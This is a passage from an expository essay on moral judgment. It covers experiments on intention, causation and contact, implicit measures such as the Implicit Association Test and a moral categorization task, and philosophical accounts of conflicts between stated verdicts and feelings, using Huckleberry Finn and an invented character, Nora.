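To test this, Cushman and Young rewrote their moral cases so that nothing important was at stake. In one moral case, Ed is driving five sick people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. In the matching case, Jack doesn't slow down to let a falling climber grab the cord. In the non-moral versions, a rock replaces the climber and the driver is hurrying to the theatre. Twenty people rated the moral cases and another 20 rated the non-moral ones.

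People saw no moral significance in how a rock fell off a cliff, but they still rated someone who acted as much more of a cause of the fall than someone who let it happen, and as intending it somewhat more. They rated means as more intended than side effects, but not as more caused. Physical contact affected neither rating. In the moral cases, all these comparisons showed a difference, probably because people who disapprove of an act also see it as more intended and more of a cause. The non-moral cases were needed to remove the influence of disapproval.

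A second experiment, with 500 people, removed either the intention or the harm. In one story, a burglar fleeing a policeman knocks a barrel towards a bystander, either to make the policeman stop and help or because the bystander is merely in the way of his escape. When the harm was an accident, people no longer judged means more harshly than side effects. When the agent intended harm but none occurred, they still judged means more harshly, by 5.34 to 4.67 on a 7-point scale of wrongness. The pattern for actions and omissions was roughly the reverse. People judged actions slightly worse than omissions in accidents (2.73 against 2.41), but not in failed attempts. These differences are small, and the first experiment had few participants, but the results fit the theory well.

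The theory leaves the contact principle unexplained. Cushman and Young suggest that the emotional force of hurting someone directly may be responsible. In *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser and colleagues describe six patients with damage to the frontal area that links emotion to decisions. They were more willing than other people to approve of throwing a man off a bridge to save five. (Such patients had done normally on Kohlberg's dilemmas, but those tests score the reasons people give and not their verdicts.)

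If Cushman and Young are right, a person who says "it's wrong to hurt someone on purpose" has stated her moral rule correctly, but she can't state how she decides what counts as causing or intending a harm, and her explicit ideas about this may not help. Cushman and Greene give the example of a marksman whose winning shot costs a rival the prize money he needed to fly home. The rival's aunt chokes at dinner, and he isn't there to save her. The aunt would have lived if the marksman had missed, so his shot meets one common definition of a cause, but most people wouldn't say that he caused her death.

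### When people disown the principle

On either account, people's verdicts are far better evidence of the principle than their justifications are. People state both aloud, so the difference is not between what they say and what they feel. To learn what Nora counts as a wrongful lie, we should ask for her verdicts on forty lies before we ask for her principle. We should ask about the lies one at a time and far apart, because people who see Ned's case and Oscar's in one sitting nearly always judge them alike.

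Suppose we then show her the pattern and she rejects it, as some people rejected the contact principle. She now knows that two of her verdicts are inconsistent, but not which one to give up. She could decide that pushing the man is no worse than dropping him with a lever, or that using the lever is as bad as pushing him. Her rejection is also some evidence that contact influenced her verdicts without being part of what she means by "wrong", just as the position of the stockings influenced shoppers without being part of what they meant by quality.

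But her rejection may not be stable either. Cushman and Greene report a study in which about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy judged a case like Denise's and a case like Frank's, and later said whether they accepted the principle of double effect. Those who saw the case like Denise's first were about 30 per cent more likely to accept the principle, and the effect was as strong among ethicists with doctorates. One reaction to an unfamiliar principle shouldn't count for much if the order of two examples can sway experts on a principle they have probably argued about for years.

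Nora's later judgments would be more informative. The study of the three principles ended once people had given their explanations, so it did not test whether those who disowned the contact principle kept following it. Nora might disown the rule about advantage and still condemn every lie she later hears about that benefits the liar, in which case rejecting the rule would not have changed her judgments. If she began to excuse kindly meant lies that happened to benefit the liar, she would no longer be following the rule, and the record of forty lies would show only how she used to judge.

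## What do implicit measures of moral evaluation detect?

Nora stated her forty verdicts and her principle, but the timed sorting task she did a week after the dinner didn't require her to say what she thought of anybody. Psychologists turned to such tasks partly because a person's response speed can reveal connections that the person doesn't mention. Kurdi and Banaji (2022), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, trace the idea to memory research of the 1970s and 1980s, which found that people respond faster to the word "nurse" after seeing "doctor" than after an unrelated word. If related ideas speed each other up, a person who connects liars with unpleasant things should be slow when a task makes her group liars with pleasant ones. The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, relies on this, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

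### Scoring Nora's sorting task

The standard version has seven rounds, according to Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*. In a version adapted to Nora, she would first sort names, pressing one key for people she knows to be truthful and another for people she knows to have told white lies. In the second round she uses the same keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. In the third and fourth, names and words are mixed, with truthful people and pleasant words on one key and liars and unpleasant words on the other. In the fifth she practises sorting the names with their keys swapped, and in the last two liars share a key with pleasant words.

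Here are eight invented response times from the mixed rounds, in milliseconds.

| What shared a key with pleasant words | Response times | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful people | 520, 600, 680, 960 | 690 |
| Liars | 540, 700, 800, 960 | 750 |

Nora is 60 milliseconds slower on average when liars share a key with pleasant words. The usual score, called D, divides this difference by the standard deviation of all her response times, which is about 173 milliseconds. Her score is 60/173, or 0.35. Without the division, people would tend to get large scores just because their responses are generally slow and erratic. D can range from −2 to 2. A real test uses 120 responses instead of eight.

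The score compares two groups, so Nora could get 0.35 because she warms to truthful people and feels neutral about liars. It also concerns pleasantness, and many unpleasant things aren't wrong. Replacing "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "right" and "wrong" would help only a little, because a link between two ideas can mean several things. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of the field, gives the example of meeting a stranger alongside someone we like. We come to like the stranger if we believe the two are friends, and to dislike him if we believe they are enemies. Likewise, Nora could associate "liar" with "wrong" without condemning liars.

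### Murder, then baking

Cameron and colleagues wanted a test in which people make actual moral judgments. In each trial of their Moral Categorization Task, a yellow word appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a brief blank and then a blue word. Each word names either a wrong, such as murder, or something neutral, such as baking. Participants must ignore the yellow word and, before a deadline, press one key if the blue word names something morally wrong and another if it doesn't.

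People can't fully ignore the yellow word. In the first experiment, students who had 400 milliseconds to respond mistakenly called a neutral act wrong 34 per cent of the time when the yellow word named a neutral act, and 47 per cent of the time when it named a wrong one.

Not all of these errors come from the yellow word, because people in a hurry also guess. To separate the causes, the researchers fitted a model with three stages, built much like the CNI model of moral dilemmas. With probability I (intentional judgment), the person manages to follow the instructions and answers correctly. If she fails, then with probability U (unintentional judgment) she answers as if she were judging the yellow word. If neither happens, she falls back on a habit, answering "wrong" with probability B (response bias) and "not wrong" otherwise. The paper gives these equations for the four pairings of words:

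| Yellow word | Blue word | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | I + (1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)B | (1 − I)(1 − U)(1 − B) |
| Wrong | Neutral | I + (1 − I)(1 − U)(1 − B) | (1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)B |
| Neutral | Wrong | I + (1 − I)(1 − U)B | (1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)(1 − B) |
| Neutral | Neutral | I + (1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)(1 − B) | (1 − I)(1 − U)B |

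A student with a 400-millisecond deadline sees "murder" and then "baking". The estimates for that group were I = .32, U = .35 and B = .51, so she fails to follow the instructions with probability 1 − .32, or .68. She calls baking wrong because of "murder" with probability .68 × .35, or .24, and out of habit with probability .68 × .65 × .51, or .23. The total before rounding is .46, and the students made this error 47 per cent of the time. In fitting the model, the researchers set U to zero after neutral words because they were interested in reactions to wrongs. If the first word is "tennis", the probability that she calls baking wrong is therefore .68 × .51, or .35, and the observed rate was 34 per cent.

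The researchers gave other students more time:

| Deadline | Intentional judgment (I) | Unintentional judgment (U) | Response bias (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 milliseconds | .32 | .35 | .51 |
| 500 milliseconds | .38 | .31 | .53 |
| 800 milliseconds | .76 | .38 | .46 |

Extra time more than doubled intentional judgment and made no detectable difference to the other two. According to the model, people with more time make fewer mistakes because they follow the instructions more often, but "murder" influences them just as much when they don't. The evidence that this influence stays constant is weak, because each group had only 20 to 23 students and the model estimates U only from the occasions when people fail to follow the instructions, which were rare at 800 milliseconds. The true value of U at that deadline could plausibly be anywhere from .23 to .54.

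### Wrong, or merely bad?

The word "murder" is unpleasant and also names a wrong. To separate the effects of these two properties, Cameron and colleagues added unpleasant words that name no wrong, such as "cancer", "rabies" and "bankruptcy", and matched them to the words for wrongs on how negative and arousing people find them. In an experiment with 100 students, U was .21 after words for wrongs and .12 after the merely unpleasant words. The difference was similar in a later experiment (.22 against .12). So something about the moral content of the words has its own effect, but unpleasantness alone produces roughly half of what the task detects.

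In the same experiment, the unpleasant words sometimes appeared in blue, which meant participants had to judge them. The correct answer was that these things, such as cancer, are not morally wrong, but participants answered incorrectly 52 per cent of the time even after a neutral yellow word. The model couldn't fit these answers, and the researchers left them out. They suggested that people had trouble separating a bad feeling from a moral judgment. That is probably right, but it also gives reason to doubt that people given half a second are applying the concept "wrong" rather than something closer to "bad".

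Another worry is that the task detects what people know society condemns rather than what they themselves condemn. To test this, the researchers had 58 students type in two acts that violated their own core beliefs, and used one of these as the yellow word. U was .28 for the students' own examples and .27 for the standard ones. But the students most often typed murder, rape, cheating and lying, which society also condemns, so the result doesn't settle the question. A better test would use acts that a person judges differently from those around her.

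### Traits and a vote

Cameron and colleagues pooled 235 people from the first four experiments and found that those with a higher U differed slightly in character. U after wrongs correlated −.20 with psychopathic tendencies, .17 with a tendency to feel guilty about one's own bad behaviour, and .24 with how much being a moral person mattered to someone's sense of who they are. It wasn't reliably related to how much money people said they would want before violating a moral standard. U after merely unpleasant words had no significant correlation with any of these traits. The largest correlation, .24, means the two measures share about 6 per cent of their variance. All the traits came from questionnaires, so these results show some agreement between the indirect measure and what people say about themselves, but not that it detects anything people leave out.

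To get evidence about conduct, the researchers went to polling stations in North Carolina on the day in 2012 when the state voted on a constitutional amendment against gay marriage. They analysed data from 63 voters, who did the task with "gay marriage" among the words. Those who had voted for the amendment mistakenly called neutral acts wrong 8 per cent of the time after seeing "gay marriage" and 3 per cent of the time after a neutral word. Those who had voted against it made this mistake 5 per cent of the time in both cases.

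U was .71 among supporters of the amendment and .10 among opponents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The voters answered slowly and made very few errors, and the plausible range for supporters ran from −.05 to 1.46, although a probability can't exceed 1. Cameron and colleagues call the result preliminary. When they asked people directly how wrong gay marriage was, the answers were strongly related to the vote.

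### Accidents, failed attempts and victims

The yellow and blue words test reactions to kinds of acts that people learned to condemn long ago. Other researchers have studied how people implicitly evaluate someone they have just learned about, and whether they take that person's intentions into account.

*Implicit evaluations of moral agents reflect intent and outcome* varied intention and outcome separately in two studies. In the first, people learned about someone who meant well but caused harm by accident, someone who tried to cause harm and failed, or someone who meant harm and succeeded. An Implicit Association Test compared that person with someone who meant well and did no harm. The second study used all four combinations of good or bad intention and outcome, and compared each person with someone whose actions had no moral significance. In both studies, implicit evaluations depended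 on what the person intended and on what happened, such as someone falling from a bridge.

Stated evaluations of wrongdoers also depend on outcomes and intentions. If implicit evaluations are crude associations between things people have encountered together, the effect of a bad outcome is easy to explain. The effect of a failed attempt is harder to explain, because nothing bad happens and the reader has to think about what the person was trying to do. A defender of the associative view could reply that a story about an attempted murder still pairs the person with the idea of murder.

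The positive evaluations of victims are harder to explain away like this. Kurdi (2021), *Implicit Evaluation of Moral Agents and Moral Patients*, reports four experiments with 3,740 people in which groups described as victims got more positive implicit evaluations than either perpetrators or neutral groups.

Some evidence points the other way. Kenward, Berggren and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit social associations for geometric-shape agents more strongly influenced by visual form*, used simple shapes that behaved socially. People could say what each shape had done, yet their implicit associations depended more on how the shapes looked than on what they did. People may not care much about how a shape behaves, but the result suggests that understanding what someone did doesn't guarantee that an implicit evaluation will follow.

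The studies of wrongdoers and victims were unlikely to find a conflict between implicit and stated evaluations, because participants formed both from the same short description. Nora's wince and her principle about white lies have had decades to form, and quite possibly have different sources.

### How much one score can show

These findings are about averages over many people. To say that Nora herself has a less favourable implicit evaluation of liars, we need to know how far off her score of 0.35 could be.

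Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated how precise an individual's score is on six indirect measures, using data on race, politics and self-esteem that included 6,902 people who had taken the Implicit Association Test. They drew 2,000 random samples from each person's responses and measured how much the score varied between samples. The table shows the results for racial attitudes, next to the labels that Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the test, formerly gave people.

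| Score (D) | Old label | Range compatible with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

If a test about liars were equally precise, Nora's 0.35 would be compatible with anything from almost no preference for truthful people to a strong one. Someone who scored 0 might have a moderate preference in either direction. Project Implicit has since stopped giving people these labels. These ranges reflect only the randomness of responses within one sitting, not how much Nora's score might change by next month. An earlier estimate discussed by Cummins and Hussey also allowed for doubts about whether the test measures the attitude at all, and put the range for a score of 0.30 at −0.51 to 1.11.

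The Implicit Association Test was the most precise of the six measures, and the evaluative priming task was among the least precise. The Moral Categorization Task may be imprecise too, because in both tasks people respond to one item straight after seeing another. Cameron and colleagues had trouble of this kind when they fitted their model to each person separately. Of the initial 245 people, the calculation did not reach a solution for nine, and the model fitted another 21 poorly.

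More trials would make scores more precise by reducing random error. But Cummins and Hussey point out that even a perfectly precise score would leave open the question of what it measures.

### Predicting what people do

If implicit evaluations matter morally, they should have some effect on conduct. Nearly all the large studies of that effect concern attitudes towards social groups, especially racial attitudes, rather than moral judgments of acts. They are the best available evidence on whether indirect measures add anything to simply asking people, but we should be careful about applying them to Nora and lies.

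Axt, Buttrick and Feng compared four indirect measures in 120,882 volunteers on ten topics, including race, religion, age and weight, and tested how well each measure predicted 25 outcomes per topic. The best predictor was a version of the Implicit Association Test that presents only one group, for example Black people without White people for comparison. Responses to the group that doesn't face stigma seemed to weaken the other tests' predictions, which suggests that Nora's test should have left out the truthful people. All the outcomes were answers to survey questions, such as which policies people supported and how they expected to feel when meeting members of a group, so the study doesn't show whether indirect measures predict what people do.

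*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that does look at behaviour. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree. They gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect measures, questions about their racial attitudes, and laboratory tasks that can reveal discrimination. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in discrimination. The indirect measures correlated modestly with discrimination and explained about 2.5 per cent of the variance beyond self-reports.

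The researchers used a statistical method that corrects for measurement error. Without that correction, an indirect test can appear to predict behaviour independently of people's stated attitudes, even when those attitudes fully explain the behaviour. This happens when the questionnaire measures the attitudes imprecisely and the indirect test, which correlates with them, picks up some of what the questionnaire missed. According to Axt, Buttrick and Feng, this false result becomes more common in ordinary regression as samples get larger.

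Some evidence suggested that the indirect measures did better among people who scored low on self-control tasks or were less motivated to control their prejudice. That makes sense if most people restrain their first reactions when they can. The collaborators disagreed about whether 2.5 per cent is encouraging. The figure is small, the laboratory tasks were unreliable, and nobody knows how the result carries over to hiring or policing.

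In the one moral case where researchers compared both kinds of measure with actual misconduct, the result was the opposite. In *The Implicit Component of Moral Disengagement*, Fida, Ghezzi and colleagues (2022) studied how students excuse cheating. They argued that the Implicit Association Test was unsuitable because it can't distinguish "I cheat" from "I think cheating is legitimate". They instead used a test that presents whole statements, such as "It is not serious to cheat if no one is damaged". Participants answer as if they agreed with the excuses in one round and as if they rejected them in another. Those who answer faster in the first round than in the second get a higher score for implicitly excusing cheating.

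When students had a chance to cheat, only the implicit measure was associated with whether they did. Fida and colleagues expected this because they saw cheating as a decision people make on the spot, when they believe they won't suffer for it. They also cite 2009 research by Marco Perugini and Luigi Leone, in which an implicit measure of how moral people consider themselves predicted moral behaviour and a self-report measure did not.

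Questionnaires may be least useful when people have a motive to deny something, as they do with cheating. But people also have a motive to deny racial prejudice, and what they said about it still predicted discrimination much better than the indirect measures did. The cheating studies used a measure that the same researchers had just developed, and nobody has tested it on the scale of the research on race, so I would treat them as a promising exception.

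### One attitude or two?

Suppose Nora grew up believing every lie was shabby, and argued herself out of it in her twenties. In 2000 Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed that in cases like this the old attitude remains alongside the new one. Nora would have dual attitudes, an old one that comes to mind automatically and a newer one that takes some effort to retrieve. On this view, her wince when Tom praised the dinner and her verdict that he did nothing wrong each express an evaluation she really holds.

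Russell Fazio's rival account involves only one stored attitude, which comes to mind automatically. What a person then says depends on whether she has the time and motive to think further. On this account, Nora winces because she dislikes lies, but given a moment, she thinks about the host's feelings and concludes that this lie was fine. Quick responses should differ from considered ones under both accounts, so the difference alone doesn't show which is right.

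A third possibility is that much of the difference comes from error in the tests. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, from the blog Replication Index, makes this case against the adversarial collaboration on race. The blog belongs to the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a long-standing critic of the test. The collaborators assumed that implicit and stated attitudes were separate, and estimated that the two correlated .41. They inferred the implicit attitude from what four indirect measures had in common. Two of these contributed very little, so the inference relied mostly on the other two, both versions of the Implicit Association Test. People's scores on these two will be similar partly because the tasks are nearly identical, whatever their attitudes.

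Schimmack refitted the data with two models. The first, with a single attitude behind all twelve measures, fitted poorly until it allowed three pairs of similar measures to be related for other reasons. It then fitted very well and left no clear division between implicit and stated attitudes. The second model kept two attitudes but assumed that the Implicit Association Test was no more valid than one of the other indirect measures. The estimated correlation between the two attitudes rose to .74, so they would share about 55 per cent of their variance, compared with 17 per cent in the original analysis.

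Schimmack chose the three extra links after looking at the data, which always improves the fit, though all three are plausible. In the second model, the correlation was still reliably below 1. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for two attitudes depends heavily on an assumption about the tests, but for these two reasons it doesn't prove that people have only one. A low correlation between two measures isn't enough to conclude that Nora has a second, hidden view of liars.

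### Guessing one's own score

Researchers disagree about whether people are aware of their own implicit evaluations, and Gawronski (2019) traces the disagreement to two research traditions. Researchers using priming tasks emphasized that people can't help the reaction, but did not claim that people are unaware of it. The idea that people don't know about their own implicit attitudes comes mainly from work on the Implicit Association Test.

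One way to find out is to ask people to predict their scores. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues described the test to participants and had them do this for five pairs of social groups. Their predictions followed the pattern of their own scores, so a person could tell for which groups her preference would be stronger. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 exact replications in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, and participants predicted the pattern in all of them. But Goedderz (2023) notes in her dissertation that the same participants systematically underestimated their results and described them with the wrong labels, which may be why people are often surprised by their feedback. Rivers and Hahn reanalysed the 2014 data in *What Cognitive Mechanisms Do People Reflect on When They Predict IAT Scores?* and concluded that people predict a mixture of the reactions that come to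 mind and their own ability to control them.

People can predict their implicit scores accurately without introspection, just as Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can report causes accurately without it. Someone who knows that she dislikes a group, or that people like her usually do, can work out roughly how she will score. In 2023 Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi found that people predicted their own scores better than observers could from demographic details alone, but that the predictions followed people's stated attitudes more closely than their implicit ones.

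The cleanest test creates new attitudes in the laboratory. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris ran four studies with 4,448 people. They pushed people's implicit and stated attitudes towards the same thing in opposite directions, so that anyone who guessed their implicit attitude from their stated one would be wrong. In some studies, people's predictions of their implicit attitudes were unrelated to their actual ones. In the others, only people whose implicit and stated attitudes still agreed predicted accurately. Kurdi and colleagues conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people who predict them well are mostly inferring them.

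That result is strong evidence about new attitudes that take minutes to form. It may not apply to an evaluation like Nora's, which she has felt often enough to notice, and she was aware of wincing. But if she had to predict her score on a test about liars, her principle that white lies are fine would lead her to guess too low, and the wince would help only if she thought of it.

Asking people to make such predictions can also change what they say they think. Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* reports six studies in which people predicted how they would respond to pictures of minority groups. Afterwards, their stated preferences were closer to their implicit ones, they expressed more bias, and they were readier to admit being biased. Perhaps they had noticed a reaction they used to ignore. Or they may have given that reaction more weight because the experimenter had just drawn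 attention to it, much as looking for reasons can temporarily shift a person's verdict. If Nora thought hard about her wince and then spoke less kindly of Tom, we wouldn't know which had happened.

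## When words and feelings conflict, which is the person's moral concept?

Nora's wince and her verdict on Tom conflict over a small lie. Philosophers usually discuss such conflicts through a much graver example, from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in slave-owning Missouri, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck's conscience torments him. Everyone he knows thinks helping a slave escape is stealing, and Miss Watson never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft ashamed of his weakness.

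Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's struggle over whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. A person's morality is the set of principles she sincerely accepts, however bad they are. Sympathy covers every kind of fellow-feeling, including a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone, but it isn't a judgment about what one ought to do. According to Bennett, all the reasons in the episode are on the side of conscience. Huck thinks about Miss Watson, her property, and what he could have done to stop Jim. When Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, Huck feels sick but finds no reason in this to change his plan. In 1895, Twain described the chapter as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience".

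In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly suggests there may have been more to the feeling than that. In her preferred version of the story, Huck has spent weeks noticing that Jim talks, worries and believes in omens much as he does. He never thinks this through, but he starts treating Jim as a person, and even apologizes to him. When the time comes to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because Jim is a person, which is what makes betrayal wrong. So Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, doing the right thing against one's own best judgment. She compares it with the more common case of people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches.

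### What did Huck's feeling respond to?

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that the rest of the novel doesn't fit either reading. When Jim says he would have his children stolen out of slavery if their owner refused to sell them, Huck sympathizes with the owner. Later, Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns Jim's rescue from captivity into a game. The boys hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats that bite him. Huck shows no concern about any of this. His sympathies can't be a reliable check on his principles, because his principles have partly shaped them.

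Clarke also suggests an alternative to the motive Arpaly proposes. Huck may have unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get, which would explain the lie to the slave hunters equally well. To tell the two motives apart, we would have to vary the case, as Cushman, Young and Hauser did with their dilemmas, and see whether Huck would protect another runaway. In the novel, Huck meets about a dozen other slaves afterwards and shows no particular concern for them, which suggests that he was responding to Jim as a friend more than to anything Jim shared with other people.

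Arpaly's general point doesn't depend on Twain's text, since someone could act from the motive she describes even if Huck didn't. But she is asking whether such a person deserves credit, and philosophers dispute that too. Sliwa (2016) argues that a right act earns moral credit only if the person knows that it is right. Whoever is correct, a person can respond to the right reasons without using the concept "wrong" at all, as a kind dog might.

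In a later paper with the same main title, Arpaly argues that people with terrible moral views still mean the same thing by "wrong" as we do, which would include Huck. Newton and Einstein were both writing about gravity, though their theories of it were very different. Kant thought it was wrong to sell one's hair, yet nobody thinks he was writing about something other than morality. A slave owner and an abolitionist could argue about slavery without talking past each other, which would be impossible if they meant different things by "wrong".

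If this is right, Huck has our concept and misapplies it. The sorting test is then ambiguous, because its result depends on which answers count as correct. If we go by the verdicts Huck is surest of, his words pass and his feeling fails, since he is quite sure that helping Jim is wrong. If we go by which acts really are wrong, his feeling does better, at least that day on the river. Much of the disagreement about words and feelings comes from people using different standards of correctness.

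### The verdict as a commitment

The best case for the stated verdict comes from the philosopher Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Nora whether she believes that Tom did wrong, she answers by thinking about Tom, the host and the dinner, not by examining herself. Moran uses the term transparency for the way a person answers a question about her own belief by considering whatever the belief is about. An answer reached this way, which he calls an avowal, commits her to the truth of the belief.

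Moran contrasts avowal with what can happen in psychoanalysis. A patient may become convinced, from her dreams and behaviour, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she considers whether that person did betray her, she finds that he didn't, or that she can't say. She can report the feeling but can't avow it. Moran argues that even if she became perfectly accurate about all her feelings, and knew them without inference, she would still lack ordinary self-knowledge, because her opinion of what the other person did would make no difference to what she felt.

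Nora can defend her verdict on Tom, or withdraw it if she learns that he was flattering the host to get a loan. If her wince persists whatever she learns about him, she can only observe it, and it is something that happens to her rather than a view she holds.

Avowals can still be wrong. Moran says that an avowal is one piece of evidence about what a person believes, to be weighed with the rest. Someone who never keeps her resolutions can't ignore that record and announce that she will be in bed by midnight. Her statement is partly a prediction, and her record is evidence against it.

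The main difficulty is that people can take responsibility for a view that doesn't guide their actions or judgments. Huck accepts full responsibility for a principle that he can't bring himself to follow, and people in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had rejected minutes before. An avowal shows what someone is prepared to stand behind now, but it doesn't by itself show whether the same view produced her earlier judgments or will produce her next one.

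Critics have also called Moran's account too intellectual. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) accepts that many beliefs are hard to put into words. Someone may know the way home but struggle to give directions, because what she knows is more like a map than a set of sentences. He also counts a dancer who follows the music as using reason, since she is trying to get something right and can correct herself. This makes his account more plausible, but it weakens the case for finding a person's moral concept in her words rather than her feelings. If a dancer can respond to reasons without stating them, a wince could also be an attempt to get something right.

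### Feeling as a trained detector

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that some moral feelings reflect what a person has learned. Neuroscience suggests that the emotional system learns flexibly from experience and keeps updating its assessment of what is good or bad in a person's surroundings. Psychologists had often described moral intuitions as fast, automatic reactions triggered by a situation.

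*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) retells one of his examples, about an imaginary defence attorney. She has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. A growing unease leads her to drop her usual detached style, and she speaks from the heart and wins. At first she couldn't have said what was wrong, but years in court had taught her to notice it. Her unease was neither a reflex nor a conclusion she had reasoned out.

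Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, tries to explain how such learning could go beyond what a community teaches. When rats rest after exploring a maze, their brains replay its routes, including shortcuts they have never taken. People can likewise use imagination and empathy to work out how things are for someone else, and so learn about harms nobody has pointed out to them. Railton doesn't assume that everything learned this way is moral, and he lists six marks of a moral point of view: it is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't appeal to special authority, guides thought and action, and is concerned with harm and benefit.

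Huck's concern for Jim met this standard only in part. He learned on the raft, contrary to what he had been taught, that Jim missed his family as much as a white man would. But his concern was neither impartial nor general.

Greene agrees that intuitions can be intelligent, but replies that training can still go wrong in two ways. The learner may train on cases that don't represent the ones she will later face, as when someone learns to fish in the Caribbean and then goes ice fishing in Manitoba. Or the feedback may reward the wrong things. When groups disagree about morality, for example, each group's approval may train its members to feel more strongly that their own side is right. An intuition can also be flexible while it forms and rigid afterwards. Someone who decides that it is justified to push one man off a footbridge to save five can override her horror at the idea, but can't make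 it go away.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related argument that philosophers who appeal to moral intuitions still need to give a reason to trust them, even if the intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning.

These objections explain a good deal about Huck. He had spent weeks in close company with Jim and probably knew very little about Jim's children, and the people around him had always rewarded sympathy for owners. Nora's case is similar. If most of the lies that upset her as a child were selfish, her wince may be a good guide to selfish lies but a bad guide to Tom's. Feeling can therefore be the better guide in a particular case, but we need to know how the person acquired it before we can say so.

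### Two attitudes, or part of one

Other philosophers doubt that the person has one real evaluation. In 2008 Tamar Gendler proposed that people have another kind of mental state besides belief, which she called alief. An alief associates a way of seeing something with a feeling and a readiness to act. For example, visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, but many tremble as they step onto it. In Gendler's terms, Nora believes that Tom's remark was fine but has an alief that it was shabby.

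Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) explains such conflicts with belief alone, which he thinks people can have in part. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, feel and act in certain ways. Suppose a professor argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but is always a little surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark. She has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief, so it is neither quite true nor quite false that she believes it. Neil Levy (2015) describes implicit attitudes as patchy endorsements, which respond to some evidence and support some inferences, but too unreliably to be beliefs. His account fits the experiments fairly well, since people's implicit evaluations of wrongdoers reflected intentions in some studies but depended more on looks than on conduct in another.

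These accounts are attractive because they don't have to explain away half of the evidence. On these accounts, Nora really is divided, and the side we see depends on whether we ask her a question or watch her face.

Moran's criticism of an earlier theory is a problem for some of them. In 1989 Georges Rey had distinguished the attitudes that people avow from the "central" attitudes that explain their behaviour, and compared them to the two different stones that we call jade. Moran replies that if the attitudes were different kinds of thing, they couldn't conflict. There would be nothing wrong with Nora having both her belief and her "central" attitude, and the theory would lose the conflict it was meant to explain.

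This applies most directly to alief. Gendler could answer that a belief and an alief conflict in practice because they push a person to do different things. That is enough for the trembling visitor, who only has to decide whether to take another step. It is less satisfying for Nora, who is wondering whether Tom did wrong and cares about her wince only if it bears on that question. Schwitzgebel and Levy largely avoid this difficulty, but their descriptions are most useful to an observer. If the host asks Nora whether Tom wronged him, she can't very well answer that she is in between because she winced.

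### Sorting as a skill

In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) propose that people learn to class acts as right or wrong in the same way they learn other categories, such as "things to pack into a suitcase". Toothbrushes and spare clothes have little in common until someone has to travel, and frequent travellers put the category together faster than other people. In their view, each time someone treats an act as wrong, she gets better at doing so, until it becomes a habit that feels like seeing a plain fact.

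Context affects every act of sorting. In one experiment, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone had used one when a boat sank than after reading that the ball was well worn. Everyone knew that basketballs float, but only the sentence about the boat made that fact relevant. Similarly, Nora might see the same lie as a kindness when she is thinking about the host and as a deception when she is thinking about Tom.

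This account does not need a hidden rule. Someone who has often classed hitting and kicking as wrong may come to class "harming people" as wrong, and other people may call this one of her values. McHugh and colleagues say that such values can look like rules without governing a person's judgments. The account also fits moral dumbfounding, since people can practise a verdict without practising the reasons for it. Outside morality, people have similarly struggled to explain why they did or didn't count an imaginary creature as a cat.

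The account also predicts that people will judge a friend's wrongdoing more leniently than a stranger's, and will focus on the friend's act rather than the friend's character. Over time, this leniency should make them more tolerant of that kind of act in general. Studies support the claim about leniency, but the spread of tolerance from one friend to everybody is still a prediction. If it is correct, Nora's principle about white lies may come partly from having friends like Tom.

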